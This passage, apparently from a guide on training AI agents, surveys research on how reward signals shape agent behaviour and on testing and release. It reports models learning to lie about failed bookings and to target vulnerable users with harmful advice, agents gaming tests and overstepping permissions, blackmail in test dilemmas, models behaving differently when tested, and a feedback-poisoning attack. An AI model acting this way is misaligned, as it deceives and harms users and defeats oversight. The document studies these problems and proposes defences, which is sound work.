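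Some sycophancy would remain even if a developer stopped using votes. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. Each checkpoint was shown a moral question and an answer it had supposedly given, followed by either a user's contrary opinion or a neutral remark. In most lineages, models switched answers more often after the contrary opinion than after the neutral remark even before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training then raised or lowered the average, typically by about 11 percentage points.

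Training had a large effect on which questions led a model to give in to users. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Huang and Cai could predict these questions far better from the model's previous training stage than from a sibling model trained differently from the same base. A new checkpoint can therefore have the same average sycophancy as the old one but give in on different questions, so developers need to compare the results question by question.

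### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Sycophancy is a fairly mild way to earn approval. Six months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had used simulations to find out whether training on users' votes could produce something worse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and repeated the following steps:

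1. The chat model talks to simulated users. Another model wrote their situations beforehand.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software counts the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO, the method that needs only a good or bad label for each run, updates the chat model.

They did this in four settings, with 128,000 opening situations in total.

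| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the risk, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the dangers |
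| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree even with extreme views |

The booking setting is the closest to an agent's work. The model could call a booking tool, but every call returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. With training, the model began to say the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it questioned whether the trip was a good idea or asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong.

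Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had rarely shown it outside the advice and politics settings. The same thing happened with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Targeting a small minority

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated that setting with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sensible advice, while a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Each user's background description hinted at which group they belonged to, for example by calling them gullible or independent. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful answers while still treating the others properly.

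Training can favor harmful answers even if few users are susceptible to them. Suppose susceptible users rate a harmful answer 9 and a sensible one 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. The harmful answer then gains 4 points with a susceptible user and loses 5 with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, harmful answers raise its average rating only if more than five ninths of users (about 56%) are susceptible. If it can, it can give harmful answers to susceptible users alone, which raises its average rating however few of them there are.

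The hint could be unrelated to character. In one variation, half of the users were susceptible and identifiable only by their favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only as the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

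On public benchmarks of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original, probably because the benchmarks lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Checking a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent could therefore miss this kind of manipulation.

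### Fixes that helped, and fixes that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on public benchmarks, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to detect.

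In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the trained model still behaved harmfully. It had learned from borderline conversations that the filter let through, and its behavior became more harmful than the behavior in them. The weaknesses of judge models described earlier therefore matter even when the judge only decides which conversations to leave out of training.

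Checking the reservations database wouldn't catch an agent that discourages the trip, because there would be no reservation. But the tool log records the failed call, so the developer can measure how often the agent tells users about such failures. If this rate falls while ratings improve, the agent may be learning to hide failures.

### Would real users have the same effect?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their simulation are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up a harmful habit don't reliably give a chatbot better ratings afterwards. The researchers say their aim was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not how often it does. This can happen even if only a few users reward harmful behaviour, because the model can target that small minority. Williams and colleagues also cite another 2024 study in which training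 on feedback from real evaluators led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct.

This is a good reply to the objection that most users are sensible, but it doesn't show how small the minority can be. The simulated users who rewarded harm did so consistently, and in the 2% experiment their background made them easy to recognise. But real ratings are sparse and noisy. When people react to only one message in a thousand, as they did with Meta's hearts, a small group may leave too few ratings for the model to find a pattern.

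The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed support the assumption that some real users reward risky answers. But they did not train a model on those ratings, so their study shows that the incentive exists, not that training on it makes a model give riskier answers. Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, though this doesn't show that the training caused them.

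The direct experiments all used models from 2024. Newer models may have safety training that is harder to undo, but they are probably also better at inferring what a user is like. Williams and colleagues also expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. The effect of user profiles on 14 models in 2026 suggests that current models adapt to the person they are talking to. Going from inappropriate agreement to manipulation that looks deliberate is a much larger step, and developers shouldn't assume that it will happen or that it can't happen in better models.

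### Votes from attackers

Some people may vote dishonestly to change the model for everyone. This is called feedback poisoning. It requires only an ordinary account, not access to the training system.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this with open models. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to answer sometimes falsely and sometimes truthfully, then votes for the false answers and against the true ones. After training on these votes, the model may give the false answer to someone who asks a normal question.

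The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO and 2,000 training examples. Of these, 200 came from the simulated attacker, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The results depended heavily on what the attacker planted and how the researchers tested it:

- **An imaginary animal.** On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false description 65% of the time, up from 5%.
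- **False financial news.** It chose the false report 80.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions, up from 34%.
- **Insecure code.** It chose a common but unsafe shortcut in 53% of multiple-choice questions and used it in 60% of the programs it wrote.

When the researchers asked about the animal or the news without offering answer choices, the model mostly gave its original answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer only 16% of the time. The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing behavior than to overturn something it has learned. If so, coding agents are an attractive target, since their training data already includes plenty of insecure code.

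The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The planted claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to KTO's, but judging by these rates, the training method seems to make a considerable difference.

Adding more honest votes did little to weaken the attack. With 100 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The number of hostile examples mattered more than their share, perhaps because hostile examples all push the model in one direction while ordinary votes are about other things. General ability hardly changed, so a broad regression test would probably miss the attack.

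These experiments show that poisoning is possible under conditions that favour the attacker, but not that anyone has done it to a commercial service. Every hostile vote in the experiments went directly into training, whereas a company may filter votes or use only some of them. If it uses a random 1%, an attacker who casts 100 votes gets about one into the training data.

### Possible defences

Hillel and colleagues call for defences but don't test any, so the following ones are untested against this attack.

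A developer can limit how many votes from one account enter training. If an attacker needs 100 votes and the limit is two per training cycle, the attack takes 50 accounts in one cycle or one account over 50 cycles. With a five-hour cycle like Composer's, 50 cycles take only about ten days, so the limit should also cover a longer period. The limit offers less protection if accounts are free and easy to create.

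Anomaly checks can look for accounts that vote repeatedly on one narrow subject, or for prompts that supply the answer the user then praises. Neither pattern proves an attack. A security team, for example, may have good reasons to ask about the same library all week, so it is better to send suspicious votes to a reviewer than to delete them automatically.

Holding votes back for a few days gives these checks time to find patterns across many accounts. The developer can also use the delay to compare factual claims with reliable sources and run a security scanner on the code that users approved. However, the delay slows the fast cycles described earlier. One compromise is to train quickly on signals that are hard to fake, such as passing tests, and hold back votes on facts or security.

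If each user has a separate model, hostile votes harm only the user who casts them, but no model can learn from other users' feedback.

### Private data in the training set

Even honest feedback can cause harm if it comes with private information. OpenAI lists information that users provide among the sources of GPT-5's training data. It filters the data to reduce the amount of personal information rather than to remove all of it.

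An agent's sessions can be more sensitive than chats because they include whatever its tools return. In the phone-number example, the coding agent might run the export on real data to reproduce the crash. The trajectory would then contain customers' names and phone numbers, even though the developer only asked for a bug fix.

A trained model may memorise such details and repeat them to somebody else. Researchers have retrieved training data from language models, though they could not necessarily retrieve any particular phone number. Masking tool output, as in behaviour cloning, lowers the risk, but it doesn't help if the agent copies a number into its own message or test file. Developers should also search the agent's own turns for personal data, and preferably replace real names and numbers before logging a session.

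Deleting a session's log after training doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the session and repeat the later training without that session's data. After weeks of live updates, this could mean redoing more than a hundred cycles. Developers can avoid some of this work by waiting to train on a session until users can no longer withdraw their data, though this again conflicts with fast updates.

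### What users have agreed to

A provider's terms determine which conversations it may use for training. The terms can differ for personal accounts, business accounts and rated conversations, so a user's refusal of training in one product may not apply everywhere.

Sharma and colleagues explain that Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them, and that a rating applies to the whole conversation. Somebody who clicks thumbs-up because the last answer was helpful may not realise that Anthropic will also keep the medical question they asked twenty messages earlier for longer. A short notice beside the button could show what the click will share and let the user submit one answer instead of the whole conversation.

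An opt-out keeps a person's sessions out of training if the provider applies it before the data enters the training set, but it doesn't protect that person from habits the model learns from other people's sessions. Opt-outs can also make the data less representative. If lawyers and doctors opt out more often than hobbyists, the agent will learn less about their work, and its average rating will be a poor measure of how well it serves them.

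### People who never gave feedback

An opt-out also doesn't protect people who aren't users. The customers in the export file have no agreement with the AI provider, and they probably don't know that an agent has read their phone numbers. A company may have no right to share its customers' data, even though it can consent to share its own code.

What the agent learns can affect people other than the user. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, false beliefs most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. In some cases, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and told the user to end the relationship. A user who feels vindicated may give such a response a thumbs-up, while the partner, who might have disputed it, can't rate it.

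An agent that acts in the world can affect many people besides the user who rates it. If the user accepts insecure code from the agent, the people whose data leaks have no say in the rating. Developers can partly correct for this by counting later customer complaints, refunds and security faults. However, linking these to a particular session requires keeping more records about people who never agreed to take part.

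## Combining the sources and testing the result

Most developers combine several kinds of training data. An agent that has only copied demonstrations performs badly in situations the demonstrations don't cover, and one that has only practised alone may succeed too rarely to learn anything.

### What each source costs and risks

| Source | Cost | Speed | Expert or verifier needed | Can the agent exceed the demonstrator? | Main distortion | Worst plausible harm |
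|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Expert hours or a stronger model's runs | Fast once collected | Expert or stronger model, preferably a verifier too | Rarely | Success filters favour easy tasks | Agent submits work it never checked |
| Expert corrections | An expert's time in every round | Slow | Expert who can rescue a failing run | Sometimes | Expert uses facts the agent can't see | Agent acts on guesses as if they were facts |
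| Own attempts, scored by a verifier | Many runs per task | Days | Verifier, and an environment that resets | Yes | Gaps in the tests | Agent learns to cheat, and the habit spreads |
| Critiques | One comment per run or per recurring mistake | Days | Reliable critic | Sometimes | Wrong or overly specific advice | Agent stops using its tools |
| Judge models' scores | One or more model calls per run | Days | People to audit the judge | Yes | Judge believes confident claims | Agent claims success after failing |
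| Live feedback | Cheap to collect, costly to check | Hours to months | Neither, but many users | Yes | Users reward tone and miss faults | Agent manipulates vulnerable users |

The choice depends largely on what the developer already has. The agent can practise by itself if there are good tests and an environment that resets. A team that has experts but no tests can collect corrections or critiques. A team short of both can use judge models, as long as somebody has time to audit them.

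### The usual order

Developers commonly start with demonstrations, continue with practice in simulated environments, and finish with limited updates from live use. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that imitation followed by reinforcement learning typically gives the best results when a reliable reward is available.

Demonstrations come first because GRPO needs some successes. If an agent attempts each task eight times and succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of the groups of eight contain a success. If demonstrations raise the success rate to 20%, about 83% of the groups contain both successes and failures.

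Simulated practice comes before live updates because a failed attempt in a copied codebase harms nobody, and the agent can try again. Live use provides the best evidence of what users want, but it comes last because the agent's mistakes there affect real people.

There are good reasons to depart from this order:

- A strong model that already solves a fair share of the tasks may need few demonstrations or none. The survey warns that imitation can make a model generalise less well than reinforcement learning does.
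- If the environment can't be reset, or each attempt costs a lot, the developer may have to stop after demonstrations and comparisons between recorded runs.
- If practice stalls because the agent never solves certain tasks, it needs new demonstrations or expert corrections for those tasks.
- If users can't see the harm an agent does, or can't undo it, their reactions shouldn't train it at all.

When new demonstrations arrive, the developer also has to decide which checkpoint to train. *CUA-Master* (2026), a project on computer-use agents, restarts from the same base model each time and trains on the old and new demonstrations together, to avoid gradual drift. Reinforcement learning is the final stage.

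Another option is to mix expert solutions into reinforcement learning instead of using them beforehand. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two approaches on maths problems. Imitation followed by only 50 steps of reinforcement learning beat two mixed methods on maths tests and matched them on other subjects, using 55% of the computation of one and 41% of the other. This supports the usual order of imitation first, although the result might differ for agents, whose runs are long.

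### Dividing compute between teacher and student

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on when to switch from imitation to practice. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first imitated successful runs by its teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers saved checkpoints during this stage and started reinforcement learning with GRPO from each. They counted all the computation, including the teacher's failed runs.

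They used two benchmarks. MiniWoB++ has 30 short web tasks, and WorkArena has 33 office tasks in business software. In the table, "familiar" means unseen examples of task types the student had trained on, and "new" means task types it had never seen.

| Model | MiniWoB++, familiar | MiniWoB++, new | WorkArena, familiar | WorkArena, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
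| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

On new MiniWoB++ tasks, the combination matched the best result of pure imitation with about 6 exaFLOPs of computation instead of 11 (an exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The best time to switch was early in the imitation stage, but not right at the start.

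The results on WorkArena were less encouraging. Reinforcement learning alone achieved nothing on familiar task types. When it followed imitation, it added 7 points on those types but only 2.4 on new ones, which is close to the margin of error. After both stages, 14 of the 33 tasks remained completely unsolved. The researchers attribute this to the teacher's own limits and the lack of successes to learn from, so more practice of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

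The study covered 1,370 training configurations, and the best settings depended on how much imitation came first. For example, concentrating on tasks the agent had partly mastered helped an agent that started without demonstrations but harmed one that had already imitated the teacher. A developer who changes the length of the first stage may therefore need to retune the second. Both models are old, and the researchers say larger ones could change the trade-off.

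Studies outside agent training support the general pattern but give no universal ratio of imitation to reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one to three passes through the demonstrations, followed by a longer stage of reinforcement learning, generally gave the best accuracy on unfamiliar DNA and RNA data, while more imitation helped on familiar data. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that imitation alone beats reinforcement learning alone when the compute budget is small. In its analytical model, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rises with better pretraining but falls as the fine-tuning budget grows. Short trials from several checkpoints are a safer guide than a ratio from another project.

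### The case for staying offline

Zhou and colleagues argue that a web-research agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning, in which it keeps making new attempts throughout training. They trained their 8-billion-parameter agent, OffSeeker, to imitate 33,000 runs by stronger models, then trained it with DPO.

OffSeeker did well for its size. Its closest rival, WebExplorer-8B, was trained with online reinforcement learning. OffSeeker scored higher on three of six benchmarks and lower on the other three, including BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese web-search test (26.6% against 31.8%).

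Other results in the same comparison show that online training can improve an agent substantially, but doesn't always. WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, scored 28.3% on BrowseComp-ZH after imitation and 44.1% after reinforcement learning, while DeepDive-9B slipped from 15.7% to 15.1%. So OffSeeker shows that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but not that developers who can afford online training should skip it.

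The comparison also understates the offline method's cost. Zhou and colleagues list its search fees as zero, against more than $2,918 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive, because they count only searches during online training. Recording demonstrations takes searches too. Their questions need about 11 tool calls each, so 33,000 runs make roughly 370,000 calls. At their price of $1 per thousand searches, those calls would cost up to $370, not counting discarded runs, the attempts behind the DPO pairs, or the stronger models' fees. Offline training still looks cheaper, and the developer can reuse the recorded runs.

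### The stages of Composer 2

A commercial agent may need more pretraining before any of these. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent built on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of mostly code, then fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in environments that imitated real Cursor sessions, with the same tools and harness. Cursor has also updated other versions of Composer from live use, which is a separate stage.

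Cursor tested whether the extra pretraining was worthwhile by giving a smaller model three different amounts of it, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward after it.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The gains on public benchmarks were smaller, from 65.1% to 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench. Cursor doesn't report how much each stage contributed to these gains.

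Reinforcement learning can raise an agent's average score just by making it more consistently produce solutions it could already find occasionally. In that case, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds would hardly change. Cursor found that both the average score and this chance rose while it trained Composer 2, which suggests that the model also learned to solve new problems.

During training, the model began to write long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at one point it used no tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such behaviors and added rewards or penalties to correct them.

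### One project with $30,000

Suppose a software company wants a small agent to fix bugs in its code. The company has $30,000 and 1,200 old bugs with tests. It reserves 200 bugs for the final test and 100 for checks during training, which leaves 900 to train on. An attempt by a stronger model costs $1.50, an attempt by the small agent costs $0.25, and an engineer costs $80 an hour. For simplicity, these prices include training.

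| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the untrained agent | 100 bugs × 4 attempts | $100 |
| Collect demonstrations | 900 bugs × 4 teacher attempts | $5,400 |
| Read some of them | 120 runs × 10 minutes | $1,600 |
| Correct failed runs | 50 bugs × 1 hour | $4,000 |
| Try three switching points | 3 checkpoints × 10 updates × 512 attempts | $3,840 |
| Practise from the best one | 50 updates × 512 attempts | $6,400 |
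| Test before release | 200 bugs × 4 attempts × 2 versions, and 240 runs to read | $3,600 |
| Reserve | | $5,060 |

The untrained agent fixes 3% of the bugs, so only 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The company therefore buys demonstrations first. The teacher solves 600 of the 900 bugs at least once, and the company keeps at most two passing runs per bug so that easy bugs don't dominate the training data. Engineers take over and finish the agent's failed runs on 50 of the 300 bugs the teacher never solved.

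The company saves the agent after one, two and four passes through this data, and gives each version ten practice updates. Suppose the second version starts by fixing 18% of the bugs reserved for checks and improves fastest. After 50 more updates, it fixes 30% of them.

The agent has still never fixed 150 of the training bugs. More practice on them teaches it nothing, so the company spends $4,800 of its reserve on 60 more hours of corrections.

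More attempts would help with bugs that the agent solves occasionally. At a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) supports spending extra money on more attempts. Across three base models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, then levelled off.

The company's engineers use the agent in about 400 sessions a day, which is too few for live training in small steps. The company collects the engineers' complaints and turns the recurring ones into new practice tasks with tests.

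### New tasks and old skills

A release test needs tasks that had no influence on training, including on decisions such as when to stop. It also needs both new tasks of familiar types and tasks of new types. On WorkArena, combining imitation with reinforcement learning looked clearly better than imitation alone on familiar task types, but hardly better on new ones. A developer who tested only familiar types would have overestimated how well the skills transferred.

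Public benchmarks can mislead because models may have seen the answers in training. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce some solutions from memory. CursorBench instead uses tasks from Cursor's engineers. The typical task has a description of 390 characters and changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two public benchmarks. Cursor also runs its tests with a fixed copy of the production software, so a change in score can't come from a change in the harness.

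Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If the company's agent fixes 30% of 200 reserved bugs with one attempt each, its true rate could easily be from 24% to 36%. Repeated attempts narrow this range only partly, because they don't add new kinds of bugs.

For older skills, the developer should compare the two checkpoints task by task. Suppose the old one passes 400 of 500 older tasks and the new one passes 395. The new checkpoint may fail 45 tasks that the old one passed and pass 40 that the old one failed. Chance could easily produce the overall difference of five. But if 30 of the 45 newly failed tasks are database migrations, the agent has probably lost a skill its users need.

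### Behaviour that the reward leaves out

An agent can pass its tasks in ways its developers don't want. Vattikonda and colleagues gave their web agents administrator rights. One agent, asked to order hardware, edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form, and the test counted the order as a success. The edit stayed in place, and such changes caused other agents to fail later. A developer can catch this by comparing the environment before and after a run, including the parts the task didn't mention.

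Cursor separately tests some agent habits that task success doesn't measure. One test gives the agent questions that need only an answer and checks whether it edits code anyway. Others use vague requests or interrupt the agent halfway through a run.

More capable agents can do unwanted things outside the test environment too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. Some of them happened during evaluations, so agents need limits on network access and permissions during tests as well as in live use. Cursor, for example, routes all internet traffic from its training environments through a service that enforces rules on each request.

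### Fixes that work only on the test

When a test reveals bad behaviour, developers can train the agent on similar cases. This improves the score, but the test may no longer be a good measure of how the agent behaves in other situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage, or framing somebody for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The researchers then trained it on different sets of conversations and measured the rate again.

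| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and good reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data was the least like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, whereas in the test Claude has to act with tools. The advice data still worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size.

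The difference was larger in separate automated audits of Claude's behaviour. Training on test-like cases brought no improvement there, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on the test is risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

The quality of the advice mattered as much as its subject. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

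Models can learn values from documents as well as from conversations. In a separate experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

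Researchers still don't know how far such fixes usually carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers should therefore keep some behaviour tests that are unlike anything in the training data.

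A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but about 8% when researchers partly suppressed its internal signal that it was being evaluated. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas. That training may have taught it what such tests look like, though neither source establishes this.

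### Reading the runs

Automatic tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so people should read some runs before each release. A random sample shows roughly how common a fault is. A second sample can focus on runs that are more likely to have faults, such as unusually long runs or high-scoring runs on tasks the old checkpoint failed. If readers compare the old and new checkpoints' runs on the same task without knowing which is which, their expectations affect their judgment less.

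Readers should start with the actions and the final state of the environment, because the agent's written reasoning may leave out what drove its decisions. Lindsey reports that this problem is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

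These readers also need the power to delay a release. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to good A/B test results.

### Staged release and rollback

A developer can release the new checkpoint to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, and finally everyone. Low-risk tasks should come first. At each stage, the developer waits long enough for delayed complaints to arrive, and stops the rollout if a measure crosses a preset limit.

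The number of sessions determines which harms a stage can rule out. If a serious incident hasn't occurred in n independent sessions, its rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). A thousand sessions without an incident are therefore compatible with a rate of one in 333. It takes 30,000 such sessions to suggest a rate below one in 10,000.

Rollback means returning to the previous checkpoint, along with its harness, instructions and tool versions. The switch is worth rehearsing because a slow rollback leaves users with the faulty version for longer.

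Restoring the old weights doesn't undo what the faulty version did. Any emails it sent stay sent, and notes it saved to memory can mislead the restored version. The developer should find and remove those notes, and keep the faulty version's sessions out of later training unless somebody has relabelled them.

### How many sessions an A/B test needs

Once half of the users have the new checkpoint, the developer can compare them with the other half. In Cursor's test of live training, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The company didn't publish the starting rate, but if 20% of sessions had contained such a reply, the rate would have fallen to 19.37%, a difference of 0.63 percentage points.

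A common rule of thumb for the number of sessions in each group is

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here, 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.0063² is about 65,000 independent sessions per group. The bug-fixing company from the earlier example, with 400 sessions a day, would need almost 11 months.

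Sessions by the same person aren't independent, because some people complain more than others. If each user has m sessions and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many sessions as if they were all independent. With five sessions per user and a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1.8 times as many, or 117,000 sessions from 23,400 users in each group.

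Even a large and well-run test can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose the new checkpoint lowers the rate of dissatisfied replies from 20% to 18.5% for 98% of users but raises it to 62% for the other 2%. The average is

0.98 × 18.5% + 0.02 × 62% = 19.37%

The improvement is the same as before, but one user in fifty now has a much worse agent. Those users might all write in the same language, or use an old version of a programming language.

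To look for this, the developer can compare the checkpoints within groups of users and types of task. In a test with 65,000 sessions per version, a group with 2% of users would supply about 1,300 sessions per version, enough to detect a rise from 20% to 25%. The developer should choose the groups in advance, because 20 separate comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A second test on new sessions can show whether an alarm was real.

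Breaking down the average doesn't reveal harm if the harmed users are pleased. Models trained on simulated votes learned to identify susceptible users and give them harmful answers, which those users rated highly. Dissatisfied replies would then become less common even among the people who were worse off, so the developer also has to measure results that don't depend on anyone's opinion.
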